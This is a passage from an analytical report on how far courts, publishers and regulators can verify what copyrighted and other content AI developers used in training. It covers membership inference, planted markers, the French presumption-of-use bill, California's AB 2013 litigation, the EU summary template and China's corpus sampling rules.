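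GPT-4.1 is also a hard case for the law. If a safeguard makes a book difficult to extract, the model might not contain a copy under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a book that the safeguard only hides would still be in the weights and would still infringe, but its author might never be able to prove it. Developers with good safeguards would then be safer from lawsuits without changing what their models contain.

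### How far a finding reaches

A court that has the text of a work and a long matching output can reasonably find that the work is in the model. That finding applies only to works that somebody has tested. The Munich judgment covers lyrics by nine authors, and GEMA would need new evidence to show that the same models contain other songs from its repertoire. It could get that evidence fairly easily by asking the models for each song's lyrics, but a refusal or a garbled answer would not show whether the song is in the model.

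A defendant's victory does not prove that a model is free of copyrighted works either. The London judge said that the weights had never stored a copy, but nobody had searched them for Getty's photographs. Getty had the burden of proof and had not argued that the model had memorised any of them. Under the GDPR, a developer has to demonstrate its own compliance, so the same lack of evidence could count against the developer.

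## Copyright opt-outs and tests for whether a work was used in training

The Munich and London rulings dealt with whether works were in a model's weights. An opt-out raises the earlier question of whether the developer copied a work for training after its owner had reserved the rights to it.

### The rule and the Code

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving their works "in an appropriate manner", such as a machine-readable notice for content online. A developer then needs permission to mine those works, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms. Lawyers still argue over the wording, and *A Thousand Times No* (2025) examines what "expressly" means, who counts as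 a rightholder and what makes a notice machine-readable.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. An official can easily check that a developer has a policy, but it is much harder to check that the policy kept a particular work out of the training data.

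The voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes this duty more specific. Under its copyright chapter, signatories agree to write and follow a copyright policy, not to circumvent paywalls, and to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently. They also agree to try to prevent infringing output and to give rightholders a contact for complaints.

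Under Measure 1.3 of the chapter, which covers opt-outs, signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not fetch. They also promise to respect other machine-readable formats that a standards body has adopted or that are "widely adopted by rightsholders", in the words of AEPO-ARTIS, an association of performers' organisations.

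The Commission has been trying to draw up a list of these other formats, which it would review at least every two years. It consulted the public until January 2026 and held a workshop in June. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on the blog of the technology trade association CCIA, reports that the participants disagreed and that the Commission then delayed a second workshop. The article rejects all seven formats under discussion, including TDMRep, which French publishers developed. It also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the list to include IPTC metadata, descriptions that photographers embed in image files. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) said there was still no agreed standard and complained that developers did not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt.

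### How an opted-out article gets into a corpus

For example, a newspaper in Nantes publishes an article in 2021 about a fire at a biscuit factory. In 2023 it changes its robots.txt file to disallow AI developers' crawlers. In 2025 a developer that has signed the Code collects data for a new model. Its crawler requests the robots.txt file and, because of the rule, does not fetch the article. The newspaper can see this in its server logs.

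The crawler then visits a regional news portal that had paid to republish the article. The portal's robots.txt file allows every crawler, so the developer copies the article from there. The developer also gets a copy from a forum, where a reader had pasted the text without a byline. A robots.txt rule covers only one website, so it does not apply to copies of the article elsewhere. Metadata can stay attached to a file when it is copied, but *Copyright & AI* points out that it often gets lost, and pasted text has none.

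The developer also downloads a public web archive whose crawler copied the article in 2021, before the newspaper opted out. It is debatable whether the 2023 reservation applies to that copy, or to the copies the developer makes when it trains on the archive.

The corpus now contains three copies of the article, although the developer's crawler followed every robots.txt file it read. Since Measure 1.3 is mainly about crawling, the developer may well have kept its commitment. The newspaper knows only that the crawler left its site. If the chatbot can describe the fire, that information may have come from other papers, and the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires names only the most heavily scraped domains.

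A study for the Commission, described in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, proposes a partial remedy in the form of an EU registry of digital fingerprints computed from the content of reserved works. A developer could compute the same kind of fingerprint for every document in its corpus and remove the matches, wherever the copies came from. This should catch the portal's copy and the forum post, though probably not a close paraphrase. An inspector with access to the corpus could run the same comparison, but the newspaper has no such access and can only test the model.

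### How membership inference works

The newspaper could ask the chatbot to recite the article, but models don't memorise most of their training text well enough for that. Membership inference looks for subtler signs in a model's output that a particular item was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on classifiers, including one trained on hospital records, where a person's presence in the data can itself be sensitive.

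For a language model, the newspaper runs the article through the model and notes the probability of each token, as in probabilistic extraction. Instead of multiplying these probabilities, it averages their logarithms:

L(d) = (1/n) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t),

where n is the number of tokens in article d. Training raises L for the documents in the corpus, so a high value suggests that the article was among them. The simplest test, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, sets a threshold and counts every document above it as part of the corpus.

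This test makes mistakes because some texts are easy to predict. A weather forecast scores high even if the developer never used it, since most forecasts sound alike. Better tests correct for this with a reference model that was not trained on the text. They subtract the reference model's score from the suspect model's, giving L_suspect(d) − L_reference(d), where L is a model's score for text d.

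The most thorough tests use many reference models. The tester trains perhaps a hundred of them, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of the models are trained on the article. She then checks whether the suspect model's score is more like the scores of the models trained with the article or those trained without it.

Researchers measure how well a test works by applying it to documents they already know were or were not in the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

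### Results on language models

Some early tests on language models reached AUCs of about 0.8. But researchers had often compared old Wikipedia pages from the corpus with new pages about events after the model's training ended. A simple program can tell these apart by their wording, without using the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, instead compared training documents with held-out documents from the same sources, and the tests often barely beat guessing.

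Those tests were fairly weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the version with many reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights each. When a model went through its data only once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model, it was 0.553. The AUC rose to about 0.8 for a smaller model that went through the same data ten times.

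Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that the test had flagged most confidently for one model. Half of all the candidates were in the corpus, but only 713 of these 1,000 were. The researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore detect use that extraction would miss, but with many false positives.

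Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 methods for telling whether a document was used in training, on documents matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Two methods reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and compares the model's score for a text with how far a file compression program can shrink the text. The methods worked better on larger models, but the improvement levelled off between 13 and 32 billion weights.

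In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the official training of an OLMo 2 model with one billion weights, but swapped in some documents. They paired similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The official model was a nearly ideal reference because it was trained on the same data apart from these swaps.

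Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. The effect was clear across thousands of pairs, but individual documents varied too much for the test to identify many of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped, mostly with short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The test caught 52% of those posts, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Methods without a reference model performed close to chance.

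A newspaper with a large archive has a better chance of detecting use, because it can combine weak evidence from many articles. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a model was trained on a collection. But the newspaper would need similar articles that the developer certainly had not used, and a reference model close to the developer's own. A positive result would show that the developer had used the collection, but not that it had used the article about the fire.

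The unseen articles have to be very similar to the newspaper's own. In the same experiment, scientific papers outside the corpus became about 4% more likely per token just because the inserted documents included many papers like them. A paper gained less, about 2%, from its own inclusion. A newspaper without good comparisons could easily mistake training on other local news for training on its own articles.

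### The missing error rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better methods will not solve this problem. To convince a judge, the newspaper has to show that its test rarely gives a positive result when a developer did not use the article. To show this, it must know how the suspect model would have scored the article if it had been trained on the same data without it. Nobody outside the company can train that model for comparison, because the corpus is secret and training costs too much.

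The newspaper might estimate the error rate from articles published after the model's training ended. But these articles mention later events, which alone may make them harder for the model. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but using only those limits the test to articles from those few weeks. The developer may also have scraped the newspaper a year before the official cut-off, or added data after it.

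Even a comparison with unpublished drafts of the same article can mislead, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and developers train on that too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still score the published text as more familiar than the same text about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites mention Harry Potter so often. A report of a factory fire has less influence than Harry Potter, but other newspapers may have quoted it.

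The paper's title goes a little too far, since civil courts often act on evidence well short of scientific proof, and the OLMo 2 experiment shows that a collection can be tested if good comparisons exist. But the argument seems right for a single article in a commercial model, because the newspaper cannot say how often its test would be wrong.

### What a hit is worth

To interpret a test's results, the judge needs to know its error rate and also what share of the tested articles the developer used. Suppose a test flags 20% of the articles that a developer used and 1% of those it did not, and the newspaper tests 10,000 articles. If the developer used half of them, the test flags 1,000 used articles and 50 unused ones, so 95% of the flagged articles were used. If the developer used only one in a hundred, the test flags 20 used articles and 99 unused ones, so only 17% of the flagged articles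 were used.

So the value of a hit depends on how much of the newspaper's work the developer used, which the two sides dispute. A 20% detection rate is also optimistic for a single exposure, so the last column below uses the 3.8% from the OLMo 2 experiment, again with 1% false positives.

| Share of tested articles that the developer used | Chance that a hit is right, if the test catches 20% | Chance that a hit is right, if it catches 3.8% |
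|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 79% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 0.8% |

A negative result is even weaker evidence than a positive one. If the developer used half of the articles and the test detects 20% of those, an article that the test does not flag still has a 45% chance of being in the training corpus, down from 50% before the test. A developer therefore can't prove that it respected an opt-out by pointing to a negative result.

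### Markers planted before publication

Zhang and colleagues propose that publishers create their own comparisons in advance. The newspaper draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the web page of a new article, in code that browsers do not display. Once the model is on the market, the newspaper measures how likely the model finds that number and ranks it against numbers it could have drawn but didn't. If there are N possible numbers and the newspaper claims a hit only when its own is among the top k, then

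false-positive rate ≤ k/N.

If the developer did not use the page, nothing connects the model to the newspaper's random draw, so the planted number is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. With a million possible numbers, it would reach the top thousand by luck at most once in a thousand times. The newspaper doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the corpus, because the randomness comes from its own draw. It would have to convince the court that it drew the number at random and before publication, perhaps by depositing it with a notary.

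The marker should be meaningless to meet the condition that nothing else connects the model to the draw. Nobody reviews or quotes a hidden number, so publishing it does not change what others write.

Markers come too late for the article about the fire and everything else already online. They can also be lost before training. The reader who pasted the article into a forum would have copied only the visible text, not the hidden number. Developers often strip hidden code from web pages before training, and a developer that wanted to avoid detection could filter out anything that looks like a marker.

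Even a marker that stays in the training data may leave too faint a trace to detect. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test detected 6% of scientific papers that the model was trained on once and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, though each figure is based on only about a hundred pairs. A nine-digit number is much shorter than a paper, so it may be harder to detect. The newspaper could put the same number on hundreds of pages, but developers routinely remove repeated text. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

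A watermark slightly favours certain words throughout a text, so the signal would remain when the text is copied and pasted. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a watermark is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. No single newspaper supplies close to 5% of a commercial corpus, and its journalists might object to software choosing their words.

### A presumption of use

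Legislators could avoid much of this by shifting the burden of proof. In December 2025 the French senator Laure Darcos introduced a bill under which courts would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise. CEPIC's *Presumption of use or how to deal with unfair use* translates the original text, under which the presumption applies only where evidence about the system's development, deployment or output "makes such exploitation likely". Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the version the Senate adopted keeps this condition and covers any civil dispute with the provider of a model or system.

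Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that the bill changes the rules of evidence and creates no new right. The newspaper would no longer need to prove that the developer copied the article. It would still have to show that it had reserved its rights in the article, and the developer could still argue that it had copied the article lawfully, for instance from the 2021 archive. A chatbot answer that closely follows the article's wording might be enough to trigger the presumption. A hit in a membership test might also be enough, but a hit with only a 17% chance of being right would hardly suffice.

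The Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion in March 2026, and the Senate adopted it unanimously on 8 April. The National Assembly's leadership then kept it off the agenda in May. Debate was due on 19 November, but two days earlier Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*, reported that the bill had slipped to seventh place on the agenda. Burnod added that the wording of a compromise amendment was still unclear and that the bill's future was more uncertain than ever.

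On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution based on a report by the German member Axel Voss, which according to CEPIC takes a similar approach to the French bill. The resolution is not legislation, and only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The Commission replied by promising to look into ways to strengthen rightholders' position in enforcement, but did not mention a presumption.

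Rightholders argue that they cannot prove what happened inside a company that keeps its corpus secret. The Conseil d'État accepted this point, according to a law firm's analysis quoted in ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*. Rightholders also want bargaining power. The bill followed failed talks between them and developers, and *Tribune collective de soutien à la proposition de loi sur l’IA*, from the film and television producers' society PROCIREP, presents the presumption as leverage for negotiating licences. Developers have more reason to pay for a licence if they expect to lose in court.

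Developers reply that they cannot do what the bill requires. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) warns that they would have to prove that they had not used a work, that lawsuits would multiply and that French AI companies would suffer. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill and prefers a tax. Industry groups have warned that some models could become unavailable in France, though Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that the groups named none.

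The economic evidence is inconclusive. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study that Meta paid for, estimates that the EU's potential GDP would be €942 billion higher by 2035 under the present opt-out system than if developers needed a licence for every work. It lists a presumption of use among the barriers that the present system avoids. But the estimate is for compulsory licensing, and under a presumption of use developers could still mine works whose rightsholders had not opted out.

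The complaint about having to prove a negative is stronger for some developers than for others. Unlike the newspaper, the developer can search the corpus, and a thorough search that finds no copy of the article is decent evidence that the article wasn't used. To rely on that search, the developer would need what the British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* calls "full dataset traceability", with records of how it obtained and processed its data. The court would still have to trust that these records were complete.

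A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's downloadable model is in a worse position, because the newspaper could sue it even though it may never have had access to the training data. The bill covers providers of systems as well as models.

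## Training-data disclosure in California and the EU, and corpus sampling in China

California and the EU both require developers to describe their training data publicly. Such a description could help a newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles. China requires developers to check each item in a random sample of their training data and reach a pass mark.

### California's twelve topics

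California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post documentation about its training data on its website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The duty applies to both free and paid systems, including those released from 2022 onward.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering at least twelve topics, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The developer must name the sources or owners of the datasets, say whether it bought or licensed them, and give the period in which it collected the data. It must say whether the datasets contain anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain, and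 whether they contain personal information. It must also give the number of data points (a general range will do), describe any cleaning, and say whether it used synthetic data (data generated by a program). The topics also include what the datasets are for and when the developer first used them.

The law defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" such a system. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that this seems to reach well beyond the makers of large models, and Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) includes companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Such a company may know little about the model's original training data. The statute refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that the company has to describe only the data it added, but no court has settled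 this. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a large developer, the total would be negligible if a missing summary counted as one violation, but substantial if each Californian user counted as a separate one.

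An official can verify that a summary exists and covers all twelve topics. AB 2013 gives the state no access to the datasets, so checking whether the summary is true would require an investigation under other laws.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists four sources: publicly available data, data from partnerships, information from users and from human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It gives the datasets' size as "trillions of tokens". Popular AI reports that the statement groups data across OpenAI's systems and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The statement posted by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also lists broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material.

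Other developers have been similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped well short of describing particular datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the order of the statute and usefully discloses that some of its data is "synthetic distilled data". However, it describes the datasets' purpose in terms that no test could show to be false, saying that they further the company's mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

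Almost nothing that an outsider could extract from ChatGPT would contradict OpenAI's list of sources. A news article, a song lyric and a stranger's home address would all fit under "publicly available data". A pirated novel arguably would too, since anyone can download one from Library Genesis. To refute the list, someone would have to extract material that fits none of the four categories, such as files from a stolen laptop, and show that nobody had ever posted it online.

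The date is easier to test, because a website owner whose server logs recorded OpenAI's crawler in 2016 could challenge the statement that collection began around 2018. Users could also test the statement about their own information by typing a random number into many conversations and checking whether a later model assigns it an unusually high probability, as a newspaper could with a hidden marker. But a positive result would only confirm what OpenAI has already disclosed. Nobody outside the company can count the tokens or establish how many were synthetic.

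More specific answers would be riskier for a developer because users could check them against the model's output. A long passage of *Harry Potter* would refute a claim that the datasets were entirely in the public domain, and a single home address could refute a claim that they contained no personal information. If a developer gave a firm end date for data collection, users could test it by asking the model about later events with web search turned off. Developers can avoid these risks by answering in broad terms, and it is hard to say that this breaks the statute, which asks only for a "high-level summary".

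### The claims in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted its own statement the next day, as a precaution. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, describes that statement as a limited disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. The company asked a federal court to stop California from demanding anything more while the case continued.

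xAI's main complaint was about trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, all qualify. In its example, many developers train on court websites, but one that also thought of using Justia, a legal website, might have an advantage until its rivals found out. xAI argued that publication would destroy the secret, and that this would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. It added that AB 2013 offers no way to mark any of the information as confidential.

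xAI based its free-speech claim on the principle that the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, even about facts. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. xAI argued that the law dictates what developers must say. It also argued that the law favours some viewpoints, because it exempts aviation and security systems and because the law's supporters hoped to expose biased data. Finally, it argued that consumers judge a model by its performance, so only competitors would find the summaries useful.

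xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics is explicitly incomplete. It refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to datasets used in its development, which xAI says is a much larger group. The company said it could not tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages" long.

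### The ruling of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. But he accepted that xAI was entitled to sue, because the company had only partly complied with the law and California would not rule out enforcing it against xAI.

The judge found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field.

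The speech claim came closer to succeeding. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, a law that requires a company to disclose information directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the information counts as commercial speech. Judge Bernal held that the information here probably is commercial speech, because people can use it to choose between AI models. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He also rejected the argument about viewpoints, because the phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and neither the bill nor any legislator had used it.

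Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. For instance, someone might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data before relying on its answers. This is a good argument for disclosure, but the disclosures developers have made are too vague to support it. A doctor who reads that a model's sources include "publicly available data" still doesn't know whether they include medical journals. The judge did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, since the evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

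On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of topics gives reasonable guidance even if it is incomplete. He left the question of how training data differs from development data for later. Jones Walker, another law firm, stresses that he held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not declare the law constitutional.

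### The appeal

xAI appealed within a fortnight. Its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), argues that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had recognised was not enough. California replied in July that it has an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state regards the summaries as factual information about a product, like a label, and says they help people to compare systems and anticipate their biases. It wants a gentler test than the one Judge Bernal applied.

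Several groups filed briefs on California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve relaxed review, and that California's law does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. 28 scholars and civil society groups support Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They are also concerned about laws that cover more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the transparency rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the safety of advanced models. A lawyer for Legal Advocates told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California.

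The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is awkward for the state because the statute's list of topics is open-ended. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. A victory for xAI might not end the case, because the appeal is about whether to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continues. Judge Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, and the duty to publish remains in force.

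Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same appeals court recently let California, under another disclosure law, require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A company's account of its own datasets looks more like the reporting the court allowed. But an appeals court in Washington struck down part of a disclosure rule on conflict minerals as compelled speech, so California can't assume courts will uphold every requirement to disclose facts.

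California's lawyers defend the law by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. If the state wins on that basis, it will struggle to tell OpenAI later that "publicly available data" is too vague.

### Is a list of sources a trade secret?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, answers the trade-secret objection in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by pointing out that the law does not require developers to publish model weights, source code or every detail of a system's architecture. But xAI's claim was about sources, sizes and cleaning methods, which the law does cover. CAIDP also objects that xAI is treating other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because American courts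 sometimes protect a new combination of public information as a trade secret.

Judge Bernal's answer is better. A company that wants protection should identify the secret, and it can ask to do so in a sealed filing that competitors never see. The objection is stronger when the state demands more detail. Competitors might learn a good deal from the exact proportions of legal, medical and mathematical text in a successful model's corpus, but they learn next to nothing from the phrase "public internet data".

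The details that make a developer's statement testable are often the ones its rivals would most like to read. A regulator could resolve much of this conflict by inspecting the details in confidence, but AB 2013 provides only for publication. CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that without transparency the public can't tell whether a developer has removed it. At most, AB 2013 would lead the developer to state that it had filtered its data for safety. The developer could support that statement by publishing a list of the removed documents, but the list would help people find the dangerous material.

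### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe the summary as a way to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. They call for it to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and to take account of trade secrets.

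The Commission published the template in July 2025. Developers have had to complete it for models released since 2 August 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones. The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives the size of the training data in wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so a developer could multiply its corpus by a thousand and still report the same band.

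The second part covers sources and is more specific than anything California requires. The developer must name the large public datasets it used and say whether it licensed data from rightholders. It must describe its web crawlers and the period in which they collected data, and say whether it used data from its own users. If it used synthetic data, it must name the commercially available models that generated it, which could reveal some cases of distillation. In the third part, the developer must explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

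The template's rule on web domains comes closest to requiring a checkable list. A developer that scraped the web must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. The list must represent the different types of content. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a developer scraped two million domains and therefore lists 200,000 of them. The newspaper in Nantes that had opted out through its robots.txt file searches the list for its domain. If the domain is there, the developer has admitted to scraping the site, and the newspaper can compare the collection period with its server logs and the date of its opt-out. If it isn't, the newspaper knows only that its domain was not among the 200,000 largest, and it could still be one of the other 1.8 million that were scraped.

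The list also doesn't show which pages the developer took. For the three copies of the factory fire article, the summary would give at most the domains of the news portal and the forum, and the name of the web archive. The newspaper could find all three entries and still not know that its article was in the corpus.

Publishers might be able to detect a false list by comparing their logs. If a developer's crawler had downloaded far more from an unlisted site than from hundreds of listed ones, that would be a reason to suspect the list was false. But the omission could be innocent, since developers discard much of what they download before training.

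OpenAI has published summaries for several models using the template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, a few days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Both are labelled as first versions. The Commission expects a summary by the time a model goes on the market, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so its summary looks several months late, unless OpenAI had posted an earlier text under the same version number. Anyone can check for a delay of this kind, but outsiders can't check compliance with most of the duties on training data.

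OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. An ordinary user could not test that, but an auditor with the weights of both models could, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the original. The summary also states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Readers will therefore have to wait for OpenAI to update the summary to learn what it added for a later release.

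Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have met the duty "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data". It can easily see when a developer has left a box in the summary empty or written something evasive. A false but plausible entry could go undetected until a publisher, a former employee or a court case exposed it, although the developer would then have to answer for its published statement.

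### China's corpus checks

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources. A provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, published TC260-003, a technical document that set out what the assessment should cover.

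Under TC260-003, a provider should document where its training data came from, with a licence for any open-source data, a contract for data it bought and collection records for data it gathered itself. It should not gather pages that a website has closed to crawlers through robots.txt. It should also examine each source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

The provider then has to test the corpus as a whole. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Keyword or classification software checks a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, and 98% of that sample must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document in November 2025 and appears to keep these figures. The "T" marks it as recommended, but a company that needs the authorities to accept its filing has a reason to follow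 it.

The provider can do the checking itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the report with its filing. The 2023 rules also require providers to explain the sources, size and types of their training data to inspectors on request, and to give them necessary technical and data support. An official could therefore ask to see the records or have someone draw a fresh sample. Since none of this involves publication, xAI's objection about competitors would be much weaker, though a company might worry about what the officials do with the information.

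Passing the sampling test does not mean that the provider obtained the data lawfully. TC260-003 lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and violations of other people's rights. A reviewer can recognise a slur or a banned political slogan from the text of a sampled item, but can't tell from a news article's text whether the newspaper had opted out of collection. The reviewer would need the collection records to check, and those might show only that the article came from a portal that allowed crawlers.

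### What 4,000 items can show

Factories have long used the same method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. It measures common faults well. If 4% of a corpus is faulty, a sample of 4,000 items will contain about 160 faulty ones. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031,

or 0.31 percentage points, so about 95% of samples will give a rate between 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the corpus hardly matters. A sample of 4,000 is about as informative for a billion documents as for a million.

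A corpus passes if its sample contains no more than 160 faulty items. The chance of passing falls steeply as the true fault rate rises past 4%:

| True share of faulty items | Expected number in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the provider draws one sample and reports the result. A provider that checks its own corpus could draw again after a failure. With a true fault rate of 4.5%, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An inspector could prevent this by choosing the random numbers after the provider had fixed the contents of the corpus.

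The method is nearly useless for rare items. If one item in a million has some fault, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^4,000 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%. In a corpus of a billion documents there would be a thousand such items, and the reviewers would miss all of them 99.6% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding just one, they would have to read about three million documents. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours of work, or roughly 25 years for one full-time reviewer.

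If all 4,000 sampled items pass, the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.075% of the corpus is faulty. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain nearly 750,000 faulty ones.

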